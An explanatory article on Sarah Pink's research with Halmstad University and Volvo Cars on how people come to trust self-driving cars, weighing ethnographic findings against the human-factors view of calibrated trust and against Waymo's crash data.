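# Sarah Pink's research with Halmstad University on trust in self-driving cars

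## The partnership with Volvo Cars and the question of trust

Sarah Pink is an anthropologist at Monash University in Melbourne. Since 2015 she has worked with Vaike Fors, Thomas Lindgren and others at Halmstad University in south-western Sweden, and with the carmaker Volvo Cars, on how people experience and imagine self-driving cars, meaning cars that drive without a person having to supervise them. In their papers, the group calls these "autonomous driving (AD) cars". Their central claim is that people come to trust such a car, or fail to, through their everyday routines, relationships and circumstances, and that engineers alone cannot build that trust into the vehicle.

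### The researchers

Pink trained in visual anthropology at Manchester University, where she learned ethnographic film-making, and video is still central to her research. In an interview with Response-ability, the organisers of a technology conference, she said she had never worked in an anthropology department. Her laboratory at Monash is half in information technology and half in design. By 2018 she was also a guest professor at Halmstad, according to the university's *A human approach to designing future cities and intelligent cars* (2018).

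Fors came from pedagogy, the study of how people learn, and later became Halmstad's professor of design ethnography. Her background shaped the group's questions. In the 2018 conference abstract *How do we learn to know a self-driving car?*, Fors, Pink and Lindgren proposed looking beyond the moment when a person operates a machine and studying how a technology becomes meaningful in ordinary life.

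Lindgren had worked on car interfaces and user experience since 1999, according to his biography at Applied Anthropology. He did his doctorate at Halmstad as an industrial student employed by Volvo Cars, with Fors as his main supervisor and Robert Broström of Volvo as his industrial supervisor. His thesis, which he defended in May 2022, was about anticipatory experience, which is what people feel and expect about a technology before and while they learn what it can do. Halmstad University's *Everyday experiences in focus when developing digitalised cars of the future* (2022) gives one of his examples, a buyer who worries that a new digital car will soon be out of date.

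Others besides Lindgren had ties to both Volvo and Halmstad. Broström was an adjunct professor at Halmstad, Kaspar Raats was a second Volvo doctoral student there, and Katalin Osz held a postdoctoral post across the two. The arrangement gave the anthropologists access to test cars and working designers that outsiders rarely get. It also meant that Volvo employed several of the people who studied its drivers.

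### What Volvo wanted, and who paid

Fors, Smith and colleagues (2026) recall in *Disrupting Intelligent Mobilities Systems* that a group of human-centred designers and developers at Volvo Cars initiated contact with the Halmstad researchers in 2015. The group asked for help developing knowledge and methods to understand what people expected of autonomous driving and how they experienced it. Carmakers were then racing to put the first fully automated vehicle on public roads, but nobody knew how to make one acceptable to the public.

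Volvo's designers needed to find out what makes people feel safe and in control, how the car should behave in traffic so that its driver feels comfortable, and what people would want to do while the car drove (Rydström, Pink and colleagues, *Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving*, 2018). Earlier research had concentrated on technical development and operational safety.

Swedish taxpayers paid much of the cost, for reasons of industrial policy. Vinnova, the state innovation agency, funded the early projects through FFI, a research programme that the government and the vehicle industry finance together. FFI started in 2009 to make the industry more competitive, with climate and road safety as its target areas, according to the programme evaluation *Fordonsstrategisk forskning och innovation* (2023). In 2018 its projects were worth about €100 million a year, including about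 €40 million from the state. The later projects received funding through Drive Sweden, a national innovation programme that the government launched in 2015 to keep the country competitive in automated driving. Vinnova finances it with the research council Formas and the Swedish Energy Agency.

Four projects followed, with some overlap.

| Project | Dates | Partners | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAD (Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving) | July 2016 to November 2018 | Volvo Cars (coordinator), Halmstad University | Identify what users expect of self-driving cars and how they experience them, by joining ethnography to experiments |
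| Trust in Intelligent Cars | October 2017 to May 2020 | Volvo Cars (coordinator), Halmstad University, the research institute RISE | Study automated driving on public roads, and how growing intelligence in and around the car affects trust |
| AHA (A Human Approach) | April 2018 to October 2019 | Halmstad University (coordinator), Volvo Cars, the cities of Gothenburg and Helsingborg | Create a way for car developers, city planners and researchers to work together |
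| AHA II | October 2019 to August 2022 | The AHA partners, plus the public transport bodies Västtrafik and Skånetrafiken | Involve residents in designing local transport, above all for the first and last stretch of a journey |

Vinnova gave HEAD SEK 6.1 million, according to its *Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving (HEAD)*. Vinnova's *TIC* lists almost exactly the same amount for Trust in Intelligent Cars. RISE's *Trust in intelligent cars* puts that project's total budget at SEK 12.4 million, so Vinnova funded about half of it. AHA, a smaller trial of a method, received SEK 2.0 million, according to Vinnova's *Co-designing future smart urban mobility services* (2020).

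The subject widened over these six years. HEAD was about a car and its driver, and Rydström and colleagues expected its findings to feed into Volvo's design, development and marketing. In AHA, the university took over coordination from the company, and city planners joined whose aims included reducing the number of private cars. AHA II extended the work to two residential areas, Drottninghög in Helsingborg and Bergum-Gunnilse on the edge of Gothenburg. Its final report, Drive Sweden's *AHA II* (2022), describes aiming to put the social side of everyday life before technical innovation.

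### How much the car drives

Engineers rate automation in cars on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker et al., 2023) explains the levels by what the person in the driver's seat still has to do.

At Level 0 the car may give a warning or brake in an emergency. Level 1 adds one continuous function, either lane centring or adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Level 2 runs both together. At all of these levels the human is driving, is fully responsible and must watch the system constantly. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, for example while the car drives itself in a traffic jam, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a driverless taxi in a restricted area, does not depend on a human to take over. Level 5 removes the restriction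 on where and when the vehicle can drive itself.

The line between driver assistance and self-driving falls between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver-assistance system maintains speed, distance or lane position while the driver stays responsible. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 are self-driving, and a Level 3 car counts as self-driving only while its self-driving function is on.

Trust means something different at different levels of automation. The driver of a Level 2 car has to judge how closely to watch it, and the serious danger is watching too little. At Levels 4 and 5, Walker and colleagues expect the main problem to be that people trust the car too little and don't use it, which they consider a less serious risk.

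Volvo had planned to put up to 100 autonomous cars on the roads around Gothenburg in 2017 for its Drive Me trial, with ordinary people at the wheel, as Just Auto's *Volvo names family helping develop autonomous cars* reported. The Halmstad researchers followed five families who had a Drive Me car for a year and a half. Because of legal and technical limits, the families could use it only in what Rydström and colleagues call semi-autonomous drive, in which the car could often keep its speed, distance and lane, but the driver remained in full control and fully responsible. Fors and colleagues later described the families' experience as "level 2 and 3 driving". But under the SAE definitions, a driver who keeps full responsibility is at Level 2, so these families were using an advanced driver-assistance system.

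Volvo used Wizard of Oz tests to give people an experience closer to riding in a real self-driving car. In such tests, people use a system presented as automatic while a hidden person operates it. The company converted its XC90 model for the tests and ran them on a closed track.

### What a design anthropologist does

Anthropologists usually write about what they have observed, but nobody can observe daily life with a car that is not yet on sale. One answer is design anthropology, in which anthropologists work with designers and study present life in order to question and shape possible futures. Pink associates it with a Danish tradition that includes Rachel Charlotte Smith, who later joined the AHA projects. She also uses it to challenge economists, policymakers and technology designers, who, she told Response-ability, talk about the future as if they could predict it and assume that new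 technology will change society. In her view, people change society, and technology is part of how they do it.

The fieldwork was design ethnography, which used home visits, ride-alongs, video and workshops to inform design. Two researchers would visit a Drive Me family for dinner or *fika*, the Swedish coffee break, shortly before or after the family received its car, and include as many of the household as they could. The family drew its everyday routes on a map, sketched how people and belongings were arranged inside the car, and talked about what might change once the car could do the driving. Halmstad University's *Future Urban Mobilities* includes a photograph by Lindgren of one such drawing, an inventory of what a family kept in its usual car. A couple of months later, the researchers returned for a drive-along interview on the ordinary trip to work.

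Asking what is in the boot helps an anthropologist learn what a car does for a household, and so what a self-driving car would have to fit into. An engineer testing a dashboard has little reason to ask. Studying a handful of families this closely can show how trust works in their lives, but not how common any pattern is among drivers at large.

### The standard account of trust

HEAD's report cites *Trust in automation* (2004), a long review by Lee and See, two engineers then at the University of Iowa. Most researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, use the review as their starting point on trust. Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

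Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a system lead to an attitude toward it, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, and trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because they are very confident in their own skill and prefer to work by hand.

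People can trust a system too much as well as too little. Lee and See open with pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320, and with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Their example of too little trust is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The goal is therefore calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies along the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust below. Overtrust leads people to misuse a system, while undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") leads them to leave a capable system idle.

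People calibrate their trust in a system using information about how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Someone who distrusts a system tends not to use it, so they don't see it work and have no grounds for trusting it more. After a fault, trust declines gradually and takes time to recover.

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers use questionnaires, track how often drivers look back at the road, count how often they take back control, or record physical signs such as skin conductance. Most of this research takes place in driving simulators. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek had people complete three simulated drives at Level 3. When risk was higher, participants reported less trust, took over more often and monitored the system more. When the automation failed, trust dropped immediately and then fully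 recovered. Some studies take place outside the laboratory. Walker and colleagues describe one from 2015 in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

Researchers in the field acknowledge the weaknesses of these methods. Walker and colleagues judge that many measures of trust lack objectivity, reliability and validity, and note that most studies of automated vehicles use simulators, for about two hours per participant on average. They want longer studies in real settings, and would measure a driver's experience by the variety of situations encountered rather than by hours or kilometres.

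Pink's colleagues at Halmstad share some of these complaints but draw a more radical conclusion. In *Trust in autonomous vehicles*, Raats, Lund and Brodersen (2024) object that experimenters bring people into an unfamiliar place, stage a situation and ask them to rate their own trust, assuming that trust develops in brief encounters between one human and one machine. Two months of driving a fixed route with cruise control partly answers this objection, but it concerns a driver-assistance system and leaves out the passengers, errands and neighbours of ordinary driving.

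The group's criticism fits the experiments better than the theory behind them. "Trust does not develop in a vacuum", Lee and See wrote in 2004. They listed personal history, reputation and gossip within an organisation, and cultural norms among the influences on trust, and added that very little research had examined any of these for automation. Both sides accept that context matters, but for Lee and See it influences an attitude that one person holds toward one system, and a researcher can still compare that attitude with what the system can do. Pink, who calls trust "circumstantial", doubts that it can be separated from its circumstances in this way.

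## What the group means by trust and sharing

In a 2020 article in *Design Studies*, *Design Anthropology for Emerging Technologies*, Pink, Katalin Osz, Raats, Lindgren and Fors argued for a new view of trust. The subtitle pairs trust with sharing. Carmakers and planners talk about trusting and sharing the car as things the public has yet to agree to. The group wanted to start from what people already do in and around their cars. Pink developed the argument about trust in a 2022 book chapter, *Trust, Ethics and Automation*.

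### The stories they argue against

In 2018 Pink gave a keynote titled *Will my self driving car kill me?* at a conference of applied anthropologists. She said that designers, car companies and urban planners imagine the future in one of two ways. In the hopeful version, self-driving cars benefit society as long as people accept them, trust them and adapt as required. In the fearful version, they bring ethical and traffic problems that could be fatal. Pink objected that both versions leave out how and why people use technology.

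In an essay for Monash Lens, *Your self-driving car won't kill you*, Pink expected self-driving cars to enter people's lives through everyday trips such as the commute, the grocery run and the drive to children's sports clubs. If anyone did die, she wrote, existing inequalities and power relations would be responsible. That claim goes too far, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill someone in an equal society too, and Pink's own chapter mentions high-profile accidents involving self-driving cars.

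Pink calls the hopeful account of self-driving cars a problem-solution narrative. In this narrative, roads are dangerous, congested and polluting, and self-driving cars will solve these problems. People will benefit only if they use the cars, which requires trusting them, so distrust becomes the next problem. Engineers then offer to solve it by building human ethics into the cars.

Pink's main example is the trolley problem, a philosophers' dilemma about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. An IBM article on trust in AI discusses what a self-driving car should do if it can avoid a bus only by hitting either a baby or an elderly person. MIT researchers put similar dilemmas online for the Moral Machine experiment and collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Pink objects that most people are extremely unlikely to face such a choice, and that the dilemma won't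 affect whether they ride in a self-driving car. She calls the approach "extractivist" because it takes people's ethics out of the situations in which they act and tries to install them in a machine. Manufacturers still have to decide how a car should divide risk between its passengers and everyone else, but Pink is right that this decision would not by itself make anyone trust the car.

Pink is less consistent about surveys. In 2020 the American Automobile Association reported that 12% of drivers would trust riding in a self-driving car and that 28% of Americans didn't know how they felt. Pink says online and phone surveys rarely reveal how people truly feel, but then uses this one as evidence that the industry's ambitions don't fit everyday life.

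### Trust as a feeling about what happens next

The group had outlined its alternative at a conference in December 2018. In *Trust in self driving cars*, Pink, Raats and colleagues (2018) proposed looking for trust in people's circumstances, treating the car as unfinished, and rethinking how designers, companies and users deal with each other.

Experimenters had pictured trust as one person facing one machine. The group wanted to treat it instead as a contingent outcome of social, material and sensory circumstances, meaning that it could have been different with another passenger, on another road or on another morning. Pink describes trust as a bodily feeling about what will happen next, which people have as they move into a future they can't be sure of. On this view, a driver who lets the car keep its lane on the way home usually hasn't explicitly judged its cameras, but feels that the drive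 is all right.

The theory of trust came from Pink's earlier research with Debora Lanzeni and Heather Horst on how digital data enters everyday life and what makes people anxious about it. Their article, *Data anxieties* (2018), treats trust as a feeling or disposition towards something, which people can have without making an explicit decision. Pink later added that this feeling often comes from getting through ordinary routines. In an article on what she calls "sensuous futures", she used trust as her example of a concept that researchers should rework by studying how people sense and anticipate.

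Pink reports that people in the car studies placed trust in memories and objects, and that their trust in automated features rose and fell on different stretches of the same journey. This is good evidence that circumstances affect trust, but weaker evidence against the standard view that trust is an attitude toward the car. A sensible person with such an attitude would also trust lane-keeping more on a well-marked motorway than on a gravel road.

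Fredrick Ekman took a position between the two in his thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He studied trust as a response to the vehicle, but also took circumstances into account. He found that users always assessed an automated vehicle's behavior together with where it occurred, and he built both into a framework for designers.

### The car as an unfinished thing

Pink and colleagues describe a car as always incomplete and always likely to combine with other things in ways nobody planned, whereas carmakers normally treat it as finished when it leaves the factory. In one modest example, Rydström and colleagues found commuters using their phones to add to what their cars' automated and connected features could do.

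Pink takes part of this idea from the anthropologists Tim Ingold and Elizabeth Hallam, who observed that people call something an innovation when they look back at the finished product. She argues that promoters of self-driving cars call them an innovation while they are still in development. The promoters announce what the cars will do for society without allowing for the possibility that people will use them differently or not at all.

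This way of thinking makes it harder to match trust to what a system can do. If a manufacturer changes a car's software after the sale, its owner may have to learn its limits again. Lee and See's theory allows for this, since people can adjust their trust. But a researcher who measures trust once, in one version of the car, will miss that adjustment.

Because they see the car as never finished, Pink and colleagues want designers and companies to keep responding, after the sale, to what happens between people and their cars. Raats took this up in his doctoral thesis, which Halmstad University's *Important to build trust between humans and technology* (2023) summarises. He argues that developers should stop treating trust as an attribute of the technology and treat trustworthiness as a continuous process, in which people from different disciplines and sectors meet to learn from fieldwork. The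 article gives electric scooters as a warning. Many pedestrians adopted them as a practical alternative to the car, but many others felt less safe on the pavement, and some cities restricted or banned them.

Talking to pedestrians earlier might well have helped. But the proposal has a drawback, because a regulator approving a car for the road needs a definite version to test, and so does a court after a crash. A company that calls its product unfinished should still be accountable for the version it sold.

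### Sharing

Planners usually think of sharing as a type of transport service. The cities in the AHA projects wanted more shared mobility, according to Fors and colleagues, while Volvo had spent a century making cars for private owners. The cities treated sharing as part of the solution to a problem, much as promoters of the self-driving car treated the car.

On the AHA website, Halmstad University lists sharing, trust and innovation as concepts that came out of the fieldwork. According to the site, the researchers arrive at such concepts by looking for themes that recur across participants. They pay special attention when people do different things for the same underlying reason, because a designer can use that reason. They then compare the resulting definition with how designers and engineers use the word. Where the two differ, the new definition has a "corrective role".

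When applied to sharing, the method starts with what people already share, such as a family car, the journeys they take in it and the household jobs they use it for. Asking what would change if the car belonged to a service makes sense only after that. A planner who starts with the service is more likely to see reluctance to share as a barrier and to look for an incentive to remove it.

Pink's chapter discusses a 2019 World Economic Forum report about an imagined software assistant for electric cars. The assistant decides when to charge the car and learns whether its owner cares most about cost, convenience or range. Pink objects that people also act out of care for others, and that their priorities shift with their circumstances. The same objection applies to a car-sharing scheme that competes only on price and waiting time. A parent may want to keep a car at the door in case a child falls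 ill, even if sharing would be cheaper.

The group has left the concept of sharing open to further work. Pink's chapter discusses only trust. A later project at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre for research on automated decision-making, includes sharing among the categories it aims to examine in the daily work of developers, businesses and policymakers.

### What 258 studies measured

For *Trusting autonomous vehicles* (2020), Raats, Fors and Pink reviewed 258 empirical articles on trust in automation and automated vehicles. The articles dated from 1991 to 2019 and came from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computer systems. The review was the first stage of an interdisciplinary project that brought together ethnographic and experimental studies of trust in intelligent cars.

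They asked which themes the methods had in common, how those methods dealt with the wider context of trust, and how researchers could extend them beyond brief encounters between one person and one machine. They found that theorists already accepted that the wider context matters, but most researchers still ran experiments in simulated environments and concentrated on reliance.

Raats, Fors and Pink proposed a framework that combines experiments with ethnography, since each method can make up for the other's weaknesses. An ethnographer may notice that a driver stops trusting the car when a child is in the back seat, which an experimenter might not have thought to test. An experimenter can then test whether the effect holds for 60 drivers or only for that one. According to Vinnova's summary of the Trust in Intelligent Cars project, both kinds of method were useful, ethnography brought out aspects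 of trust that most experiments miss, and people's behaviour changed as they got used to the car.

The review is more conciliatory than Pink's chapter from two years later, in which she writes that trying to induce trust with ethical machines wastes time and money on an "impossible quest". She does not criticise all trust research, however, and she ends the chapter by inviting engineers to collaborate.

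### When the feeling is wrong

Human-factors researchers aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust, because a person can feel safe in a car that is about to crash. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes how drivers who read about a system's limits tend to forget the ones they never encounter on the road. Pink says that trust often grows out of routine. If so, routine can also produce overtrust, because a driver on uneventful commutes learns nothing about the situations in which the system fails.

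Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) tested how far people's confidence differs from expert opinion in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* Three engineers developing a Level 4 vehicle, a modified Renault Twizy, rated from 1 to 5 how reliably it would handle nine situations on city streets. Then 62 students and university employees encountered the same situations in a driving simulator. The experimenters paused the drive just before each one and asked participants to rate, also from 1 to 5, how sure they were that the car could handle it.

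The participants trusted the car significantly less than the engineers' ratings warranted in three situations, which involved a bus, a pedestrian crossing and a roadblock. They trusted it significantly more than the ratings warranted at a junction and on an uphill road. There was no significant difference in the other four situations. Their general trust in automated vehicles rose during the session from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, although they never saw the car deal with any of the nine situations.

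That small rise fits Pink's view that trust is often a feeling rather than a judgment of performance, and it shows why safety researchers worry about such feelings. But the comparison with the engineers is weaker than it looks, because they were giving opinions about a vehicle they had to imagine in its finished state. Walker and colleagues were therefore comparing two sets of beliefs, with no record of what the car could do.

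Pink and her colleagues can reply that they explain how trust arises without claiming it is always deserved. Pink has also discussed distrust as something other than an obstacle. She took part in Monash University's *Trust in Automated Decision-Making panel discussion*, which included the question of when people should let distrust take its course.

The reply works for the theory but not for the advice Pink draws from it. She tells designers to create circumstances in which people can feel trust, and a designer who did this for an unsafe car would put its passengers in danger. The problem is greater in *Can We Trust Technology?* (2025), a short book Pink wrote with Emma Quilty, a research fellow at Monash. They question whether technology workers can produce trustworthy technology and argue for aiming at "trusted futures" instead. But people can trust a future that turns out badly, whereas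 a trustworthy car is one that deserves their trust. Someone still has to run engineering tests to find out what the car can do.

*Trust in automated vehicles* holds that people calibrate their trust situation by situation, but it acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on what a situation is for the person in the car, or when one begins and ends. Ethnographers could also help answer these questions by riding along with people on their ordinary journeys.

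### Cars that already work

A simpler explanation of trust is that people trust a car because it works. When the group began in 2015, nobody could test this on a large scale with self-driving cars. Now Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including miles without passengers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

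Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared them with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own figure for injury-causing crashes is an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

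IIHS had to discard about a quarter of the crashes in the federal data behind such comparisons because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't true crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors.

These figures are evidence against the group's more pessimistic remarks. In January 2026, Fors and colleagues wrote that self-driving cars had not realised their promise, which was fair for the private car Volvo had in mind but less fair for taxis.

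Crash rates and ride counts don't show why people get into driverless cars. A crash rate measures the car's performance, and a ride count measures use, which Lee and See kept separate from trust. Someone may take a driverless taxi because it is cheap or nearby and still be nervous all the way. Passengers can't observe a crash rate, but they do experience one uneventful ride after another, which gives them evidence that the car works and also makes riding in it routine. To tell whether people get in because of that evidence or out of habit, a researcher would have to follow riders from their first trip and compare people who had equally smooth rides but different reasons for travelling, company and destinations.

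The group can also point out that whether a self-driving car works depends on where it is driven. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure, and that the company paused its driverless freeway rides across the country while continuing on city streets. A passenger could reasonably trust the same car on one road and not on another. A taxi company also maintains the vehicle and is responsible for it, whereas a family that owns a self-driving car has to fit it into daily life.

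Engineering is still necessary, and the group's texts don't claim otherwise. Rydström and colleagues wrote in 2018 that self-driving cars must demonstrate a commitment to safety as well as meet people's expectations. They wanted to know how to reach "optimal reliance on automation", which is close to Lee and See's aim. In her Monash Lens essay, Pink denies that designing such cars is "simply an engineering or IT problem", and her chapter calls the social and engineering sciences "equally pivotal". The claim that engineers can't build trust into a car can therefore be read as meaning that they can't do it alone. Bad engineering can still destroy trust, because people won't make a car part of their routine if it brakes for no reason every morning.

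## What the studies of drivers, families and neighbours found

The field studies covered commuters, Tesla owners, families with a Volvo research car, drivers on a test track, and neighbours near Gothenburg. These people used driver-assistance systems, rode with a hidden human driver, or talked about vehicles they had to imagine, so none of them rode in a car that drove itself.

### Commuters and their phones

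For HEAD, researchers followed 15 commuters whom they regarded as future users of self-driving cars. They visited the commuters at home, saw how they got ready for work, and rode with them along their usual route into the city, using video throughout. The commuters' cars already had features such as automatic braking, and the researchers asked the commuters to imagine a more automated version of the trip.

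Rydström and colleagues report that most of the commuters valued their smartphones more than their cars and would give up the car if they had to choose. The choice was hypothetical, so they might choose differently in practice, and their answer doesn't show whether they would trust a self-driving car. But the phone was so central to their commute that they would probably judge an automated car partly by how well it worked with the phone.

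The commuters based the future features they imagined on what they already had and needed. *Shifting Gears* (2020), an ethnology thesis from Lund University, similarly argues that drivers' experience of automatic driving shapes how they approach new automated technology. This supports the group's decision to study present routines, but it also makes the commuters' ideas about the future less reliable, because automatic braking gives a driver little sense of what it is like to stop watching the road.

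### Tesla owners waiting for their cars

People can form strong expectations of a car long before they drive it. In *Experiencing the Future Car*, Lindgren, Fors and colleagues (2019) studied how this happened on Tesla Club Sweden, an independent online forum with about 4,000 members. The forum's administrator said about a third of Swedish Tesla owners had joined.

The researchers followed the forum for ten months in 2017 and 2018. They began with 28 threads in which members introduced themselves and 25 recent and popular discussions. They picked three members who had bought a Tesla while active on the forum, and traced their posts back more than two years, to before they owned the car. They also interviewed six owners by phone for 30 to 60 minutes each, including two of these three. They observed the forum covertly, though the article quotes only people who agreed to an interview. Lindgren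 worked for Volvo, a competitor of Tesla.

Lindgren and colleagues wanted to show that anticipation continues during use and that people build it together. Earlier models of user experience had mostly treated it as a stage before use. They drew on the sociologists Tavory and Eliasoph, who distinguish a person's next move, the longer story that gives the move its meaning, and the plans that seem inevitable, such as going to work. One forum member posted images of the Tesla he had configured on the company's website. In these terms, the post was his next move and becoming an owner was the story. Encouraging replies then made it seem almost inevitable that he would order the car.

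Tesla kept adding functions through software updates after delivery, so owners continued to anticipate and discuss what their cars would do next. One owner, Adam, said he got his "wow-experiences" from reading about coming features, and that these were later confirmed in the car itself. He compared arranging places to charge the car before it arrived to decorating a nursery.

This is good evidence that people develop feelings about a car together before they have used it, but weaker evidence about trust, which was not the subject of the study. Adam also said that everyone wants to confirm they made the right decision. On a forum full of enthusiasts, that wish could lead members to trust a driver-assistance system too much. Lindgren and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a small sample of early adopters and that researchers would need to look for the same pattern among other people and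 products.

### Five families with a research car

The group studied automation in daily life most closely in the Drive Me pilot, because the five families used the Volvo research car as their main car. The researchers interviewed two more families while developing their method and included them in the analysis.

During the first home visits, the families expected a self-driving car to make everyday life simpler and more relaxed, and to take over some of their driving routines. But they weren't sure they could trust the technology, and they worried about losing their driving skills. They also wondered whether a shared car would be flexible enough and where they would put everything they kept in their current one. Better sensors might make the technology easier to trust, but they wouldn't address the other concerns.

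By the time of the drive-along interviews, a couple of months after the cars arrived, all the families knew the driver-assistance functions well and used them routinely. Lindgren concludes in the thesis *Recharging Future Mobility* that what people anticipated from the car depended on their social and physical surroundings and covered the immediate, near and distant future. For example, a driver might wonder whether the car will brake for the lorry ahead, whether the trip home will be less tiring, and whether the children will one day travel without a parent.

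The group also describes the families' experience in terms of confidence, hope and being in the moment. Only confidence is close to what Lee and See mean by trust. A family can hope that self-driving cars will make life easier without relying on the one at their home.

Because the families remained responsible for the driving, they never had to decide whether to stop watching the road. They grew more at ease with a driver-assistance system rather than a self-driving car. The home visits and drive-alongs that Rydström and colleagues describe took place in the first few months of the pilot, too early to show how trust developed over the full year and a half. People who have agreed to test a car for its manufacturer may also be more patient with its faults than people who have paid for it.

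### Letting another car in

One example from the drive-alongs shows how people learn a car. The research car could keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver could change that distance with a control. Some drivers discovered that they could also use the control when other cars tried to merge in front of them. They chose a longer distance to drop back and let a car in, or a shorter one to close the gap and keep it out.

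To do this, a driver has to know how quickly the car responds, guess what the other driver is about to do, and change the setting early enough. A manual can explain the control, but people learn the timing on the road. Rydström and colleagues describe learning the car's functions as a challenge of two-way communication between car and driver. When another driver wants to merge, that driver becomes part of the exchange too. *Entangled Intelligent Driving* (Lindgren, Fors and Pink, 2022) examines how people and semi-autonomous cars act together among other road users. An experimenter could easily miss the merging trick in a simulator, where no real person is waiting to be let in.

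Solbu, Skjølsvold and Ryghaug, researchers outside the group, have also studied how drivers adapt these systems. Their paper *Back to the Present of Automated Mobility* classifies the ways drivers "domesticate" driver assistance, or make it part of everyday life.

Treating the merging example as evidence of trust requires further interpretation. A driver who opens a gap with the distance control relies on the car to drop back smoothly, which suggests trust. But another driver might use the same control because they don't trust the car to deal with merging traffic by itself. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to ask the drivers why they did it, or watch whether they kept a foot near the brake.

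Even if the driver does trust the car, that trust may be misplaced. Someone who shortens the gap to the vehicle ahead to keep another car out leaves less time to react if that vehicle brakes hard. Learning what they could do with the control did not necessarily teach the families when it was safe to do it.

### One session on a test track

Rydström, Kopp and Broström (2018), in *Drivers Quickly Trust Autonomous Cars*, studied whether drivers would trust a fully autonomous car and could comfortably do other things in it. Participants rode around a test track in a car they believed was fully autonomous, doing activities they chose themselves, such as reading, eating, using the media display or working on their own devices. They trusted the car and found it convenient to do these things during the ride.

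The car was Volvo's Wizard of Oz XC90, so the participants were unknowingly judging a human's driving. Such a test can show how people respond to a car that drives well, but not whether they would respond the same way to a real self-driving car. HEAD's final report gives neither the number of participants nor the way the researchers measured trust, so the result is hard to assess. Volvo also had an interest in the result because it hoped to sell self-driving cars.

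Ethnographers also rode to the track and back in the participants' own cars, and interviewed them both ways. On the way there, they asked how people felt about driving and about having more automation in their everyday lives. On the way home, participants raised new thoughts about how their driving and their relationship to cars might change. This was a clever use of the test, because the interviewers could hear how one experience changed what a person expected. But they couldn't tell on the drive home whether the change would last.

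People trusted the car after one session in Volvo's test, which is surprising if trust grows out of routine. Two other studies also found that trust changed after a single drive. Walker and colleagues (2018) measured people's trust in Level 2 cars before they drove them, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, and found major changes after the drive. In the 2015 study of adaptive cruise control, trust rose most steeply after the first drive.

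Pink could reply that people brought their routines to the track. Most had probably read or eaten as passengers in other people's cars, and they knew that a carmaker had invited them to a controlled site. That fits her claim that trust depends on circumstances, but it doesn't show that trust grows through routine. It would show that only if any past experience counted as routine, which would make the claim almost impossible to test. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that people can come to trust a car in one ride, and that everyday use may then strengthen or weaken that trust.

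Engineers can also influence trust through the way a car drives. *Exploring automated vehicle driving styles as a source of trust information*, a study from Chalmers, compared defensive and aggressive driving styles in a Wizard of Oz experiment with 18 participants, who each experienced both. They rated their trust and thought aloud during the drives, then filled in a questionnaire, sketched how their trust had risen and fallen, and gave an interview. The participants found the defensive style more trustworthy, partly because it was more predictable.

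During the drives, the Chalmers participants expressed trust through feelings and comparisons, which supports Pink's view that trust is often a feeling. But the experimenters changed that feeling by changing how the car drove.

### Neighbours and an imagined pod

In the last of the five studies, which Pink did not co-author, Raats and colleagues asked how people would share a small driverless vehicle with others they knew. As part of AHA II, they held seven online workshops with 22 people aged 15 to 75 from a semi-rural area of Gothenburg. They recruited participants from earlier interviews and drive-alongs, who then brought in neighbours, friends, classmates or teammates.

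Each group first discussed how its members travelled and what they already shared. The researchers then introduced the "shared autonomous pod" as an extra way to get around. Participants used a digital map to mark the places they visited regularly, where a pod could pick them up, and where the roads might be difficult. Finally, they returned to the ideas that had come up. The researchers coded the transcripts into ten categories and grouped these into three themes: trust in other people, technology that would make sharing safer, and the opportunities a pod might bring.

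Participants talked much less about the pod's technical performance than about people. Some said they would trust it more if a friend had used it safely. Many compared it with a bus, but they drew opposite conclusions. One parent, Helle, thought a driverless vehicle was probably safer for children, because a bus driver could be drunk or fall asleep. A group of teenagers preferred to have a driver. They sat near the front of the bus because the driver could hear what a stranger said to them and throw the person off. In a pod, a passenger who felt uncomfortable would also have nowhere to move.

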